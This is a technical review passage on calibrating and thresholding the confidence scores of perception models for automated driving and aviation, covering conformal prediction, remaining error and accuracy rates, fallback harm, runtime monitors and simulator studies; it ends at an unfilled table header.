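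After fitting the correction, the developer has to check it on new data, both on average and for separate groups of detections. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, found that a detector's calibration error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping into the road often first appears. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.8 to many boxes. Two thirds of them are near the centre and are right 90% of the time, and the rest are near the edge and are right 60% of the time. Overall, 80% are right, so the scores look perfectly calibrated. A correction that uses only the score cannot fix this, because it treats both groups alike. Küppers and colleagues therefore include the box's position and size in the correction.

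The developer should decide which subsets to check, and how large a gap is acceptable, before seeing the results. Sicking and colleagues recommend this order for uncertainty estimates in general: collect the requirements, turn them into acceptance criteria, choose a method, and then test it and look for systematic weaknesses.

### When conditions change

A correction that works on familiar data can fail when the data change. Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers on 16 types of image distortion, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on the original images and under mild distortion, but the ECE rose sharply as the distortion grew stronger. Ensembles did best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

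These results came from networks that tended to be overconfident, but some newer ones have the opposite fault. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4%, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively.

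On distorted images, the newer models' uncorrected ECE fell as their accuracy got worse. The lower ECE may not be a benefit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a classifier is right 86% of the time in clear weather with an average confidence of 0.77, and right 70% of the time in fog with an average confidence of 0.68. The gap between accuracy and confidence shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02, while the error rate more than doubles.

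In the same example, correcting the scores for clear weather can make them worse in fog. If the model chooses between two answers, a temperature that raises the clear-weather confidence from 0.77 to 0.86 would also raise the fog confidence from 0.68 to about 0.76. The gap in fog would then be 0.06, three times as large as without the correction. Hekler and colleagues observed a similar effect in EVA, where temperature scaling made ECE 3.4 percentage points worse than leaving the scores alone at the strongest level of distortion.

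Their findings on photographs did not hold for medical images. After they retrained the models to classify skin lesions, calibration error again rose with classification error as the images got worse, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. A developer therefore can't assume from an ImageNet result that a driving or aircraft model will be underconfident.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks to study more realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner or photographs from a different place. For single models, the most effective step was to add unrelated images, in this case pictures of textures, which made up about a tenth of the calibration data. Simple temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as a method designed for changed conditions. The extra images probably work by making the correction more cautious, but on several tasks they made calibration on familiar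 data worse.

Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under these changes, and ensembles improved calibration further. Correcting each member before averaging and leaving out the unrelated images worked best. These results are more encouraging than Hekler and colleagues' but do not contradict them. Hekler and colleagues found the worst effects under severe distortion and fitted their corrections only to familiar images.

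Confidence scores that are better calibrated on average may also fail to show when conditions have changed. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested this on a camera-based network, with changes that included darkness and blur. Softmax confidence and dropout sampling distinguished changed images from normal ones with an average AUROC of at most 0.543, barely better than chance. Developers will probably need a separate monitor to detect when the model has left its operational design domain.

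### What is different about detectors

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but whether a detector's box counts as right depends on how much overlap with the labelled box the tester requires. The same scores can therefore be well calibrated at a required overlap of 0.5 and overconfident at 0.7.

The more serious problem is that an object the detector misses has no box and no score. Küppers and colleagues explain that they can therefore calibrate scores against precision but not recall. Suppose there are 100 pedestrians, and a detector reports 50 boxes, each with a score of 0.9. If 45 boxes are correct, the scores are perfectly calibrated, although the detector has missed 55 people.

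Most calibration measures for detectors have this gap. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists one exception, the expected global calibration error, which accounts for missed objects but has several settings that the tester must choose. Reporting recall next to the calibration error is simpler. Co-DETR had the lowest calibration error after correction among the 14 detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues compared, but it still missed 22.7% of the objects in its test images.

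Developers also have to decide what the score should mean. The usual measure, detection ECE, compares confidence with precision, but Kuzucu and colleagues prefer a score that also reflects how well the box fits the object. The two aims conflict. When the researchers fitted Platt scaling to precision, detection ECE fell from 12.8% to 0.9%, but a measure that includes box fit worsened from 13.2% to 16.3%.

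The confidence threshold also affects the result, because it determines which boxes the tester counts. Many researchers measure detection ECE on boxes above a threshold of 0.3. Kuzucu and colleagues found that the detector that looked worst at 0.3 was the best calibrated at 0.7. A tester should use the threshold the system will use in service and measure the scores after all post-processing. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that the final processing steps of Faster R-CNN, a common detector, turned underconfident scores into overconfident ones.

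Fog can affect a detector's calibration very differently from its detection performance. Kuzucu and colleagues trained a detector on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and corrected its confidence scores with isotonic regression on clear images. They then tested it on the same kind of scene with simulated fog.

| Measure (lower is better) | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error before correction | 20.3% | 18.5% |
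| Calibration error after correction | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Detection error after correction | 56.8% | 69.5% |

The calibration error here compares each score with the overlap between the box and the object. The detection error combines misses, false alarms and poorly placed boxes. The corrected scores were almost as reliable in fog as in clear weather, but detection was much worse in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws the same conclusion from this study and adds that a threshold chosen on familiar data does not guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions.

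Corrections for detectors don't always work on new data, either. On everyday images from a different source, isotonic regression increased the calibration error from 16.4% to 17.2%. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar settings, reports that calibration often fails there and that the error can differ by object type, size and region. Recalibrating is hard without labelled images from the new setting.

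### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, which needs only a trained model and some held-out examples.

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled images and will accept an error rate α of 10%. For each image, the developer calculates 1 minus the softmax score of the correct answer, which is large when the model is badly wrong. The developer then sorts these 99 values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

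$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

If the 90th value is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every answer with a softmax score of at least 0.15. An image with scores of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 gets the set {pedestrian}. One with scores of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 gets {pedestrian, cyclist}, which tells the rest of the system that the model has not settled the question. The guarantee is

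$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where C is the set for the new image X, and Y is the correct answer. It holds for any model, even a bad one, although a bad model will produce large sets that are of little use.

The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) formally defines examples as exchangeable if shuffling them does not change their joint probability. Independent samples from the same mix of conditions meet this requirement. It fails when the calibration images show clear weather and the new image comes from a foggy drive, and it usually fails for neighbouring frames from one video.

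Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases, so good results by day can offset poor ones at night. A set that always contained only "no pedestrian" could also meet a 90% target, just as the silent detector from the first section reached 99% accuracy. Developers can avoid these problems by calibrating separately on images with pedestrians, or on each set of conditions, but they then need enough examples of each.

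The guarantee also averages over the calibration samples a developer might have drawn. With 99 images, the true rate for one particular sample typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Strict targets need far more data. The aircraft sign detector's objective, an error rate of 2 in 10,000, requires at least 4,999 independent encounters. With fewer, the position given by the formula is past the end of the sorted list, and only a set containing every possible answer keeps the guarantee.

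For detectors, the prediction set has to cover the box as well as the type of object, for example by enlarging the box until it is likely to contain the whole object. If each part has a 95% guarantee and their errors are independent, both are right at least 90.25% of the time. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the errors are probably not independent, because distance and poor image quality make both tasks harder. This kind of dependence means both errors tend to fall on the same objects, so fewer objects have any error and the 90.25% still holds.

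None of this helps with an object the detector has missed, since there is no box to enlarge. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) shows such failures. It adds a guarantee that, with a chosen probability, an image has at least as many predicted boxes as real objects. That guarantee ignores where the boxes are, so a detector could satisfy it by drawing a box around a tree but not around the pedestrian beside it.

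## Letting the system act only when the model is confident

Once a model's confidence scores are reasonably well calibrated, a designer can let the system act only on predictions whose scores reach a threshold. For the rest, the system uses a fallback, such as slowing down or handing control to a person. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for automated cars in which a monitor checks the perception network for faults. When it detects one, the system isolates the network and switches to a verified fallback.

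### Remaining error and remaining accuracy

The threshold gives every prediction one of four outcomes:

| | Score reaches the threshold | Score is below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is right | The system acts correctly | The system uses the fallback unnecessarily |
| Prediction is wrong | The system acts on an error | The fallback replaces a wrong answer |

Henne and colleagues define two rates from this table. The remaining error rate (RER) is the share of all inputs for which the model is confident but wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate (RAR) is the share for which it is confident and right. All other inputs go to the fallback. For example, if a model reads 1,000 traffic signs and is confident about 801 of them, getting 800 right and one wrong, its RAR is 80%, its RER is 0.1%, and the fallback handles the other 199.

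Because both rates are shares of all inputs, a low RER does not mean that confident answers are reliable. A model that acted on only ten of the 1,000 signs and got one of them wrong would also have an RER of 0.1%. Researchers therefore also use coverage, the share of inputs on which the system acts, and selective risk, the error rate among those inputs:

$$\text{coverage} = \mathrm{RAR}+\mathrm{RER}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathrm{RER}}{\mathrm{RAR}+\mathrm{RER}}$$

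The first model has a coverage of 80.1% and a selective risk of 0.125%. The second has a coverage of 1% and a selective risk of 10%.

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, measured one for a network that classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. The score was the entropy of the softmax output, which is low when one answer gets nearly all the weight. These are the results for 10,000 test images, with the RER and RAR calculated from the error counts:

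| Coverage | Confident errors | Selective risk | RER | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% | 7.08% | 92.92% |
| 90% | 281 | 3.12% | 2.81% | 87.19% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% | 0.98% | 79.02% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% | 0.43% | 69.57% |
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% | 0.08% | 49.92% |

With perfect scores, every right answer would rank above every wrong one, and the system could act on 92.92% of these images without an error. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude that temperature scaling and similar corrections do little to close the gap between real models and this ideal, because narrowing it requires scores that rank the predictions differently.

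### The fallback's share of the harm

In a set of safety-argument templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out that some methods in the 2020 comparison reached an RAR above 80% with an RER below 0.1% on German traffic signs. Whether this is good enough also depends on what happens to the other 20% of signs. If a confident error causes harm with probability h₁ and a use of the fallback causes harm with probability h₂, the total is

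$$H = h_1 \times \mathrm{RER} + h_2 \times (1-\mathrm{RAR}-\mathrm{RER})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a confident error causes harm half the time, and the fallback fails and causes harm 1% of the time. With an RAR of 80% and an RER of 0.1%, confident errors cause harm on 0.05% of all signs. The fallback handles the remaining 19.9% and causes harm on 0.199% of all signs, about four times as many.

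If the safety target were one harmful outcome per 1,000 signs, this design would miss it even if the network never made a confident error. Confident errors account for half of the allowed harmful outcomes, so fallback failures could affect at most 0.05% of all signs. To meet the target, the developer would have to send no more than 5% of signs to the fallback, or reduce its failure rate from 1% to 0.25%.

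A stricter threshold can therefore make a system more dangerous. The next table applies the formula to the CIFAR-10 results, again assuming that half of all confident errors cause harm.

| Coverage | Harm if the fallback fails 1% of the time | Harm if it fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.54% | 3.54% |
| 90% | 1.51% | 2.41% |
| 80% | 0.69% | 2.49% |
| 70% | 0.52% | 3.22% |
| 50% | 0.54% | 5.04% |

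Of these settings, 70% coverage is best with the better fallback, and 90% is best with the worse one. With the worse fallback, acting on only half the images causes more harm than acting on all of them.

### From a safety requirement to a threshold

If the scores are calibrated, the designer can calculate the threshold that causes the least harm. A prediction with score p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting on it causes harm with probability h₁(1 − p). The system should act when this is no more than the harm from the fallback:

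$$h_1(1-p) \le h_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \ge 1-\frac{h_2}{h_1}$$

With the illustrative rates of 0.5 and 0.01, the threshold is 0.98. If the fallback fails 10% of the time instead, the threshold drops to 0.8. h₂ has to be the rate for the inputs that reach the fallback. A driver may take over safely in 99% of ordinary situations but much less often in the fog that lowered the model's confidence.

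This rule minimises harm but does not guarantee that the harm stays below a limit. For that, the developer has to count errors on held-out data. Gogulapati does this for a limit of 5% on selective risk:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each threshold, count the predictions it accepts and how many of them are wrong.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, using the binomial distribution and correcting for the number of options compared.
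4. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the limit, choose the one that accepts the most predictions.

With 1,000 calibration images, the chosen threshold accepted 846, of which 15 were wrong, an error rate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 4.03%. On the 10,000 test images, the same threshold accepted 8,482, including 174 errors, for an RER of 1.74% and an RAR of 83.08%.

The correction in step 3 is necessary because, when many thresholds are compared, one may look best on the calibration images only by chance. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. For a single threshold chosen in advance, the same 15 errors would give a bound of about 2.7%. With only 250 calibration images, the procedure had to choose a stricter threshold, and coverage on the test images fell from 84.8% to 70.8%.

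Safety requirements are usually much stricter than 5%. To show with 95% statistical confidence that the RER is below 0.1%, a developer needs 2,995 independent inputs with no confident errors. If the developer chooses among 21 candidate thresholds and applies the same kind of correction, the number rises to about 6,000.

### Which scores work best?

In 2020, Henne and colleagues compared softmax scores, dropout sampling and ensembles with two methods that change the network's training. In learned confidence, the network has an extra output for its confidence. During training, lowering that output gives the network a hint about the correct answer but also adds a penalty. In evidential deep learning, the network estimates how much evidence there is for each answer.

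Ensembles of seven networks gave the best trade-off on all three datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. On the digits, an ensemble's RER fell from 0.3% to below 0.1% with little loss of RAR. On CIFAR-10, cutting the RER from almost 12% to 2% would mean accepting an RAR of 75% and sending the remaining 23% of images to the fallback.

Softmax scores did surprisingly well on traffic signs, which Henne and colleagues attribute to their small network, which had only six layers. On CIFAR-10, a deeper network's softmax scores were much less useful for lowering the RER. Learned confidence came second on CIFAR-10, but it ran on the deeper network while the other methods ran on the small one, so its rank may partly reflect the choice of network.

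Newer results also suggest that simple scores are hard to beat. When Gogulapati combined softmax scores with a measure of how far an image lies from typical training examples in *ShiftGuard*, the AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.924 to 0.881, though this result covers only one training run and undistorted images. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), ranking the scans by softmax score gave an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.031, while ranking them by disagreement among the ensemble's members gave 0.045 (lower is better).

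Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, tested such monitors on ordinary and corrupted images. They argue that developers cannot tune a threshold on a representative sample of future errors, because nobody knows what those errors will look like. They therefore set the threshold so that the monitor rejects a chosen share of the right answers on ordinary validation images. The table shows their results for softmax scores when this share was about 10%. The last column is calculated from their rounded figures.

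| Images | Accuracy without monitor | Accuracy on accepted images | Images accepted | Approximate RER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 96% | 99% | 88% | 1% |
| Digits, corrupted | 74% | 96% | 48% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 82% | 90% | 80% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 82% | 89% | 81% | 9% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 81% | 97% | 75% | 2% |
| Traffic signs, corrupted | 79% | 97% | 70% | 2% |
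| ImageNet, ordinary | 74% | 84% | 79% | 13% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 50% | 75% | 54% | 14% |

The monitor kept the RER fairly stable, even where corruption made the network much less accurate, but it used the fallback more often. For the digits, the share of images sent to the fallback rose from 12% to 52%. The monitor also rejected about 38% of the correct answers on corrupted digits, although the threshold was meant to reject only 10%.

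No monitor was best in every test. Ensembles ranked well overall, and softmax scores did better than dropout sampling despite needing far less computation.

### How the design fails

The threshold offers no protection when a network gives a high score to a wrong answer about something rare in its training data. The RER then rises while the share of inputs sent to the fallback stays normal, so the operator sees nothing unusual. The operator can detect the problem only with correct labels from the new conditions or an independent sensor.

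Confidence scores can also respond to new conditions, but too weakly. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested ensembles that predict a number and a range meant to contain the true value. Under the strongest change in conditions, the ranges were generally wider where the errors were larger, but they contained the true value only 60% of the time. A system that acts only when the range is narrower than a limit set under familiar conditions could therefore act on too many bad predictions.

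**Misses without a score.** *TRIM* (2026) points out that confidence alone cannot reveal an object without a box, because there is no score to compare with the threshold. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pedestrians, a detector draws high-scoring boxes around 900, low-scoring boxes around 60 and no box around the other 40. A tester who counts only boxes finds no confident errors, but one who counts pedestrians gets an RER of 4%, because the car drives on as if those 40 people were not there.

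*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that detectors normally discard boxes that score below a threshold. Even a low-scoring box may therefore not trigger a fallback. Raising this discard threshold makes the car brake less often, whereas raising a fallback threshold makes it more cautious. A designer who wants both can use two thresholds. For example, the car could brake for boxes that score above 0.6 and slow down for those between 0.1 and 0.6.

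When the detector draws no box around an object, the system needs another source of information. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a separate monitor to predict when a detector has missed a person. Such a monitor can also miss people, so it needs its own tests.

A threshold tuned on easy data can perform worse on harder data. Weiss and Tonella set a threshold that let the monitor reject only 1% of right answers on ordinary digits. The RER was about 3% on those digits and about 13% on corrupted ones. A developer can find this failure by measuring the RER separately for each set of conditions.

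Sikar, Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, raised a digit classifier's accuracy from 98.46% to 99.84% by using a threshold that kept 91.76% of the images. The network had been trained on these same images, which makes them an especially easy test, so the results do not show what the threshold would achieve on new ones.

Adding difficult images to the tuning data can make thresholds worse. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested 24 monitors against nine threats, including blur, unfamiliar objects and deliberately manipulated images. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data contained ordinary images and examples of the threat being tested. Adding the other eight threats made them worse. Unrelated images did improve calibration in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, so data that help correct the scores may not help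 set the threshold.

How a developer balances the two kinds of mistake also matters. In early trials, Dang and colleagues chose thresholds by F1 score, and 116 of the 864 thresholds rejected every test image. A system with such a threshold would always be in fallback.

Like the other averages, the RER doesn't show whether errors occur in a row. If a camera takes ten images a second, an RER of 0.1% could mean one wrong image every 100 seconds, or 14 in a row about every 23 minutes. Fourteen in a row is enough to cause a crash in the stopped-car scenario of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*.

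Runs of low scores also affect the choice of fallback. The system can reasonably wait for the next image after a single low score, but not when low sun keeps the scores down for several seconds.

**The fallback may be dangerous or unavailable.** Bloomfield and colleagues note that anyone using the two rates assumes there is a safe backup, such as a vehicle that slows down and stops. But a stationary vehicle can cause harm too. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo robotaxis idling in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. These cars stopped because their batteries were empty, but a car that stops because of a low confidence score can block a road in the same way. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found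 robotaxis had disrupted emergency responses.

A fallback that works for one car may also fail when many cars need it at once. In the engineering benchmark above, one method kept its error guarantee almost everywhere, but under the strongest change in conditions it gave no answer for 85% of inputs on average. If human operators could handle 15% of all inputs, they would respond in time to fewer than one in five of those left unanswered. Fog or a software update could cause such a surge across a whole fleet, so the developer has to test the fallback at its highest plausible load as well as its average load.

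### What a requirement on confidence should contain

"The system shall act only when confidence is above 0.9" is not a sufficient requirement, because 0.9 means different things for different models. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that in Henne and colleagues' results, thresholds of about 0.7 for learned confidence and about 0.9 for ensembles separated right from wrong answers well. They argue that a requirement should instead set limits on the remaining error rate (RER) and remaining accuracy rate (RAR), and that developers should choose a new threshold whenever they retrain the model. The specification should still include the threshold, as a setting for one version of the model.

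For the traffic-sign example, with a target of one harmful outcome per 1,000 signs, the requirement could look like this:

| Part | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Conditions | The limits apply separately by day, at night, in rain and in fog, to every sign within 80 metres |
| Remaining error rate | Confident and wrong for at most 0.1% of signs, counting a missed sign as a confident error |
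| Share sent to the fallback | At most 5% of signs |
| Threshold | 0.98 for the current model version, with a new value after every retraining |
| Response time | The car starts to slow down within half a second of the first low score |

The rates are per sign, not per image, so that a run of errors on one sign counts as one failure and a missed sign counts even if it has no box. The 5% limit is valid only if the fallback causes harm in at most 1% of uses, and the 0.1% limit is valid only if at most half of the confident errors cause harm. The developer should write down both assumptions and test them.

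The response time has to come from the same kind of calculation as the detection distance. In Gauerhof and colleagues' pedestrian example, the car has 1.5 seconds between reaching the 50-metre point and starting to brake. If the software spends one second waiting for a better score, the fallback has half a second left to begin braking. A driver who needs three seconds to react, as the pilot does in the aircraft example, would be too late.

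## Does confidence track the safety of the whole system?

A fallback that depends on low confidence helps only if low confidence and danger go together. People who say that confidence tracks safety can mean three different things:

- Confidence predicts errors: a model is wrong more often when its confidence score is low.
- Confidence predicts accidents: a car is more likely to crash or leave the road soon after the score drops.
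- Better confidence scores make a safer system: if a developer raises a model's confidence or improves its calibration, the car has fewer accidents.

Researchers have often tested whether a model's confidence predicts its errors. They have also tested whether it predicts accidents, using a few simulators and small physical cars. None of the studies here directly tests whether better confidence scores make a system safer.

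### Predicting errors in traffic forecasts

The monitors in the previous section show that confidence can reveal errors on single images. A car also has to predict where other road users will go, and the evidence for that task is more mixed. In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested three prediction programs on recorded traffic and measured uncertainty from the spread of a program's forecasts and from disagreement within an ensemble of five networks.

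As its first step, one program uses an ensemble of models to classify whether a road user will go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. At the intersection that supplied the training data, the ensemble's uncertainty separated correct from incorrect classifications with an AUROC of up to 0.918, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was about as high at an unfamiliar intersection in Bulgaria but fell to about 0.79 at one in the United States. The ensemble's total uncertainty was slightly lower in Bulgaria than at the training intersection, so it would not have been enough to identify the Bulgarian intersection as unfamiliar.

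For the predicted paths, Shao and colleagues removed forecasts one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how far the average error of the rest fell. On their scale, 0 means this order was no better than random and 1 means it was the best possible. Of two prediction programs, Trajectron++ scored 0.73 and PGP only 0.24, although PGP had led a public accuracy ranking when it appeared. PGP samples many paths and groups them, which may distort the spread of its forecasts. Using ensembles raised the two scores only to 0.78 and 0.27.

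Shao and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is promising for detecting failures but that developers should use it "with caution". A confidence measure that works for one model can be nearly useless for a more accurate one, so developers have to test it again when they change the model. No car acted on these forecasts, so the results don't show which errors would have caused a crash.

### Warnings before a car leaves the road

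Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether uncertainty predicts failures of a complete driving system. In the Udacity driving simulator, a network called DAVE-2 steers a car around a track at 30 miles per hour, using only camera images. A failure means that the car leaves the track. The test data contained 265 failures from three groups of drives:

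- Extreme conditions: 21 laps with large changes in light and weather, such as snow at night.
- Moderate conditions: 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow.
- Sabotaged networks: versions of DAVE-2 with deliberate training faults, driving in sunshine.

DAVE-2 outputs a steering angle, which has no softmax score. Grewal and colleagues therefore measured uncertainty as the spread of several predictions for the same image, either from an ensemble or from one network with dropout left on. They compared this measure with two existing monitors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle reconstructs each camera image with a network trained on normal driving and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of danger. ThirdEye uses attention maps, which show the parts of the image that influence the steering.

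Each monitor raises an alarm if its highest score within a one-second window passes a threshold. Grewal and colleagues set the thresholds on sunny laps so that a small, chosen share of ordinary windows would trigger an alarm. They then looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. In the table, recall is the share of failures that had an alarm beforehand, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. Both are averages over the three warning times.

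| Monitor | Extreme conditions: recall / precision | Moderate conditions: recall / precision | Sabotaged networks: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% / 42% | 92% / 96% | 95% / 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% |
| Dropout, 32 samples | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% |
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% |
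| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% |

Ensembles did best overall. Grewal and colleagues write in their abstract that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few networks. But in extreme conditions, only the ensemble of 50 networks did this. With five or ten networks, more than half of the warnings in those conditions were false.

The comparison also slightly overstates how well every monitor performs, because the researchers chose each one's best threshold using these same failures. ThirdEye's threshold allowed alarms in 5% of ordinary windows, while the ensembles' thresholds allowed them in only 0.1%, which may explain part of ThirdEye's low precision.

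Warnings were less reliable the further ahead of a failure they had to come. On average across the three groups, the ensemble of ten caught 100% of failures one second ahead, 98% two seconds ahead and 88% three seconds ahead. In moderate weather it caught only 79% three seconds ahead. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator that found three seconds to be enough to avoid a failure, but a driver who took three seconds to react would have no time left to act. Computing time was a smaller problem, since the ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7.

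The precision figures would not apply to ordinary driving, where failures are much rarer. A false alarm in 0.1% of one-second windows means 3.6 an hour. If a car left the road once in 1,000 hours, there would be about 3,600 false alarms for each correct one, and a driver would soon ignore them. It is also unclear which false alarms the table includes, because Grewal and colleagues write in one place that they counted them on normal drives and in another that they measured precision in abnormal conditions.

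The study is good evidence that disagreement in an ensemble can predict accidents when the weather is unfamiliar or the network is faulty. It doesn't show that a single classifier's confidence score would do the same. It also doesn't cover failures of a sound network in familiar conditions, where all members of the ensemble may make the same mistake.

The ensemble apparently wasn't driving during the failures, either. They came from drives recorded for earlier work, and Grewal and colleagues trained new networks to measure uncertainty on those images. The ensemble may have been reacting to strange weather or to a car in a strange position. Such reactions are useful in a monitor, but they are different from a network's uncertainty about its own steering.

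### Why a confident answer can still be dangerous

A confidence score doesn't measure how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose a calibrated model reports an empty road with a score of 0.99, and a mistake would cause a crash half the time. The risk of a crash is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If the same model reads a parking sign with a score of 0.70, and a mistake would cause a crash once in 1,000 cases, the risk is 0.30 × 0.001, or 0.03%, so the more confident answer is about 17 times as likely to cause a crash.

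The score also leaves out how much time the car has. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the CARLA simulator to test a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while five object detectors look for the sign. The researchers average the five confidence scores, counting any below 0.20 as zero. They calculate that the car needs 25.55 metres to stop, and they require an average score of at least 0.75 by the time the car is that far from the sign.

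In clear weather with the sign fully visible, the detectors met this requirement easily. In a harder test with heavy rain and a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the average score was about 0.05 at 25.55 metres and rose above 0.75 only at 11 to 12 metres. The stopping calculation allows one second to react, during which the car travels 13.4 metres, so a car that waited for a score of 0.75 would pass the sign before it began to brake. A tester who looked only at the highest score during the approach would have missed this problem.

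The requirement in that test should have been stricter, because Vassilev and colleagues used the stopping distance for a dry road throughout, and their own formula gives about 51 metres on a wet one. On the other hand, they chose the limit of 0.75 themselves, and a car could begin to slow down at a lower score. The simulated car kept a constant speed and never acted on the detections, so the danger is inferred from the stopping calculation rather than from observed crashes.

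Missed objects further weaken the link between confidence and safety, even for ensembles. Vassilev and colleagues also recorded a real, human-driven car approaching a stop sign at 25 miles per hour while someone stood in front of part of the sign. At the stopping distance of 19 metres, all five detectors scored the sign below 0.20. Disagreement was therefore close to zero even though all five had missed the sign. The detectors would also agree on low scores on an empty road, so neither a low average nor low disagreement could have served as a warning.

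In a second drive, at 10 miles per hour, the average score fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 metres from the sign, then recovered before the car reached the stopping distance of 6 metres. A controller that ignored short drops would be unaffected, but one that released the brakes at every drop would stop late because of a brief perception error.

### Giving the controller a range of possible errors

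*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) shows the effect of the controller. In CARLA, a car has to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Two networks estimate that distance and the car's position and heading in the lane. The paper combines three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios.

When the controllers received exact values from the simulator, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. When they used the networks' estimates, the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in all 45 scenarios with rain or fog, and in no others. The controllers were therefore adequate, and perception errors caused every failure.

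Miao and colleagues' remedy is to replace the single estimate with a set of possibilities. They trained another network on about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true values. For each new estimate y, it produces a set M⁻¹(y) of true situations that could have led to that estimate. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous one were real:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x\,\in\,M^{-1}(y)\,\cap\,R} J(x)$$

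Here J measures how dangerous a situation is, and R contains the situations from which the car can still stay safe. Suppose the networks estimate that the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away, and the set of possible distances runs from 22 to 36 metres. The controller brakes as if the vehicle were 22 metres away. A confidence score of 0.8 could not support this decision, because it does not show how large the error might be or in which direction.

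Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe under certain conditions. The most important is that the true situation always lies in the set. Another is that an action that is safe in a dangerous situation is also safe in a less dangerous one. This second condition is reasonable for braking, but it can fail for steering. If the car might be too far left or too far right, correcting for one makes the other worse.

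With the sets, the car was safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios that had failed, and its journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true situation was outside the set. On separate test data, the set contained the true situation 91.2% of the time. The 12 failures were spread very unevenly over the controllers:

| Steering method | Safe in rain and fog, networks' estimates alone | Safe in rain and fog, with sets |
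|---|---|---|
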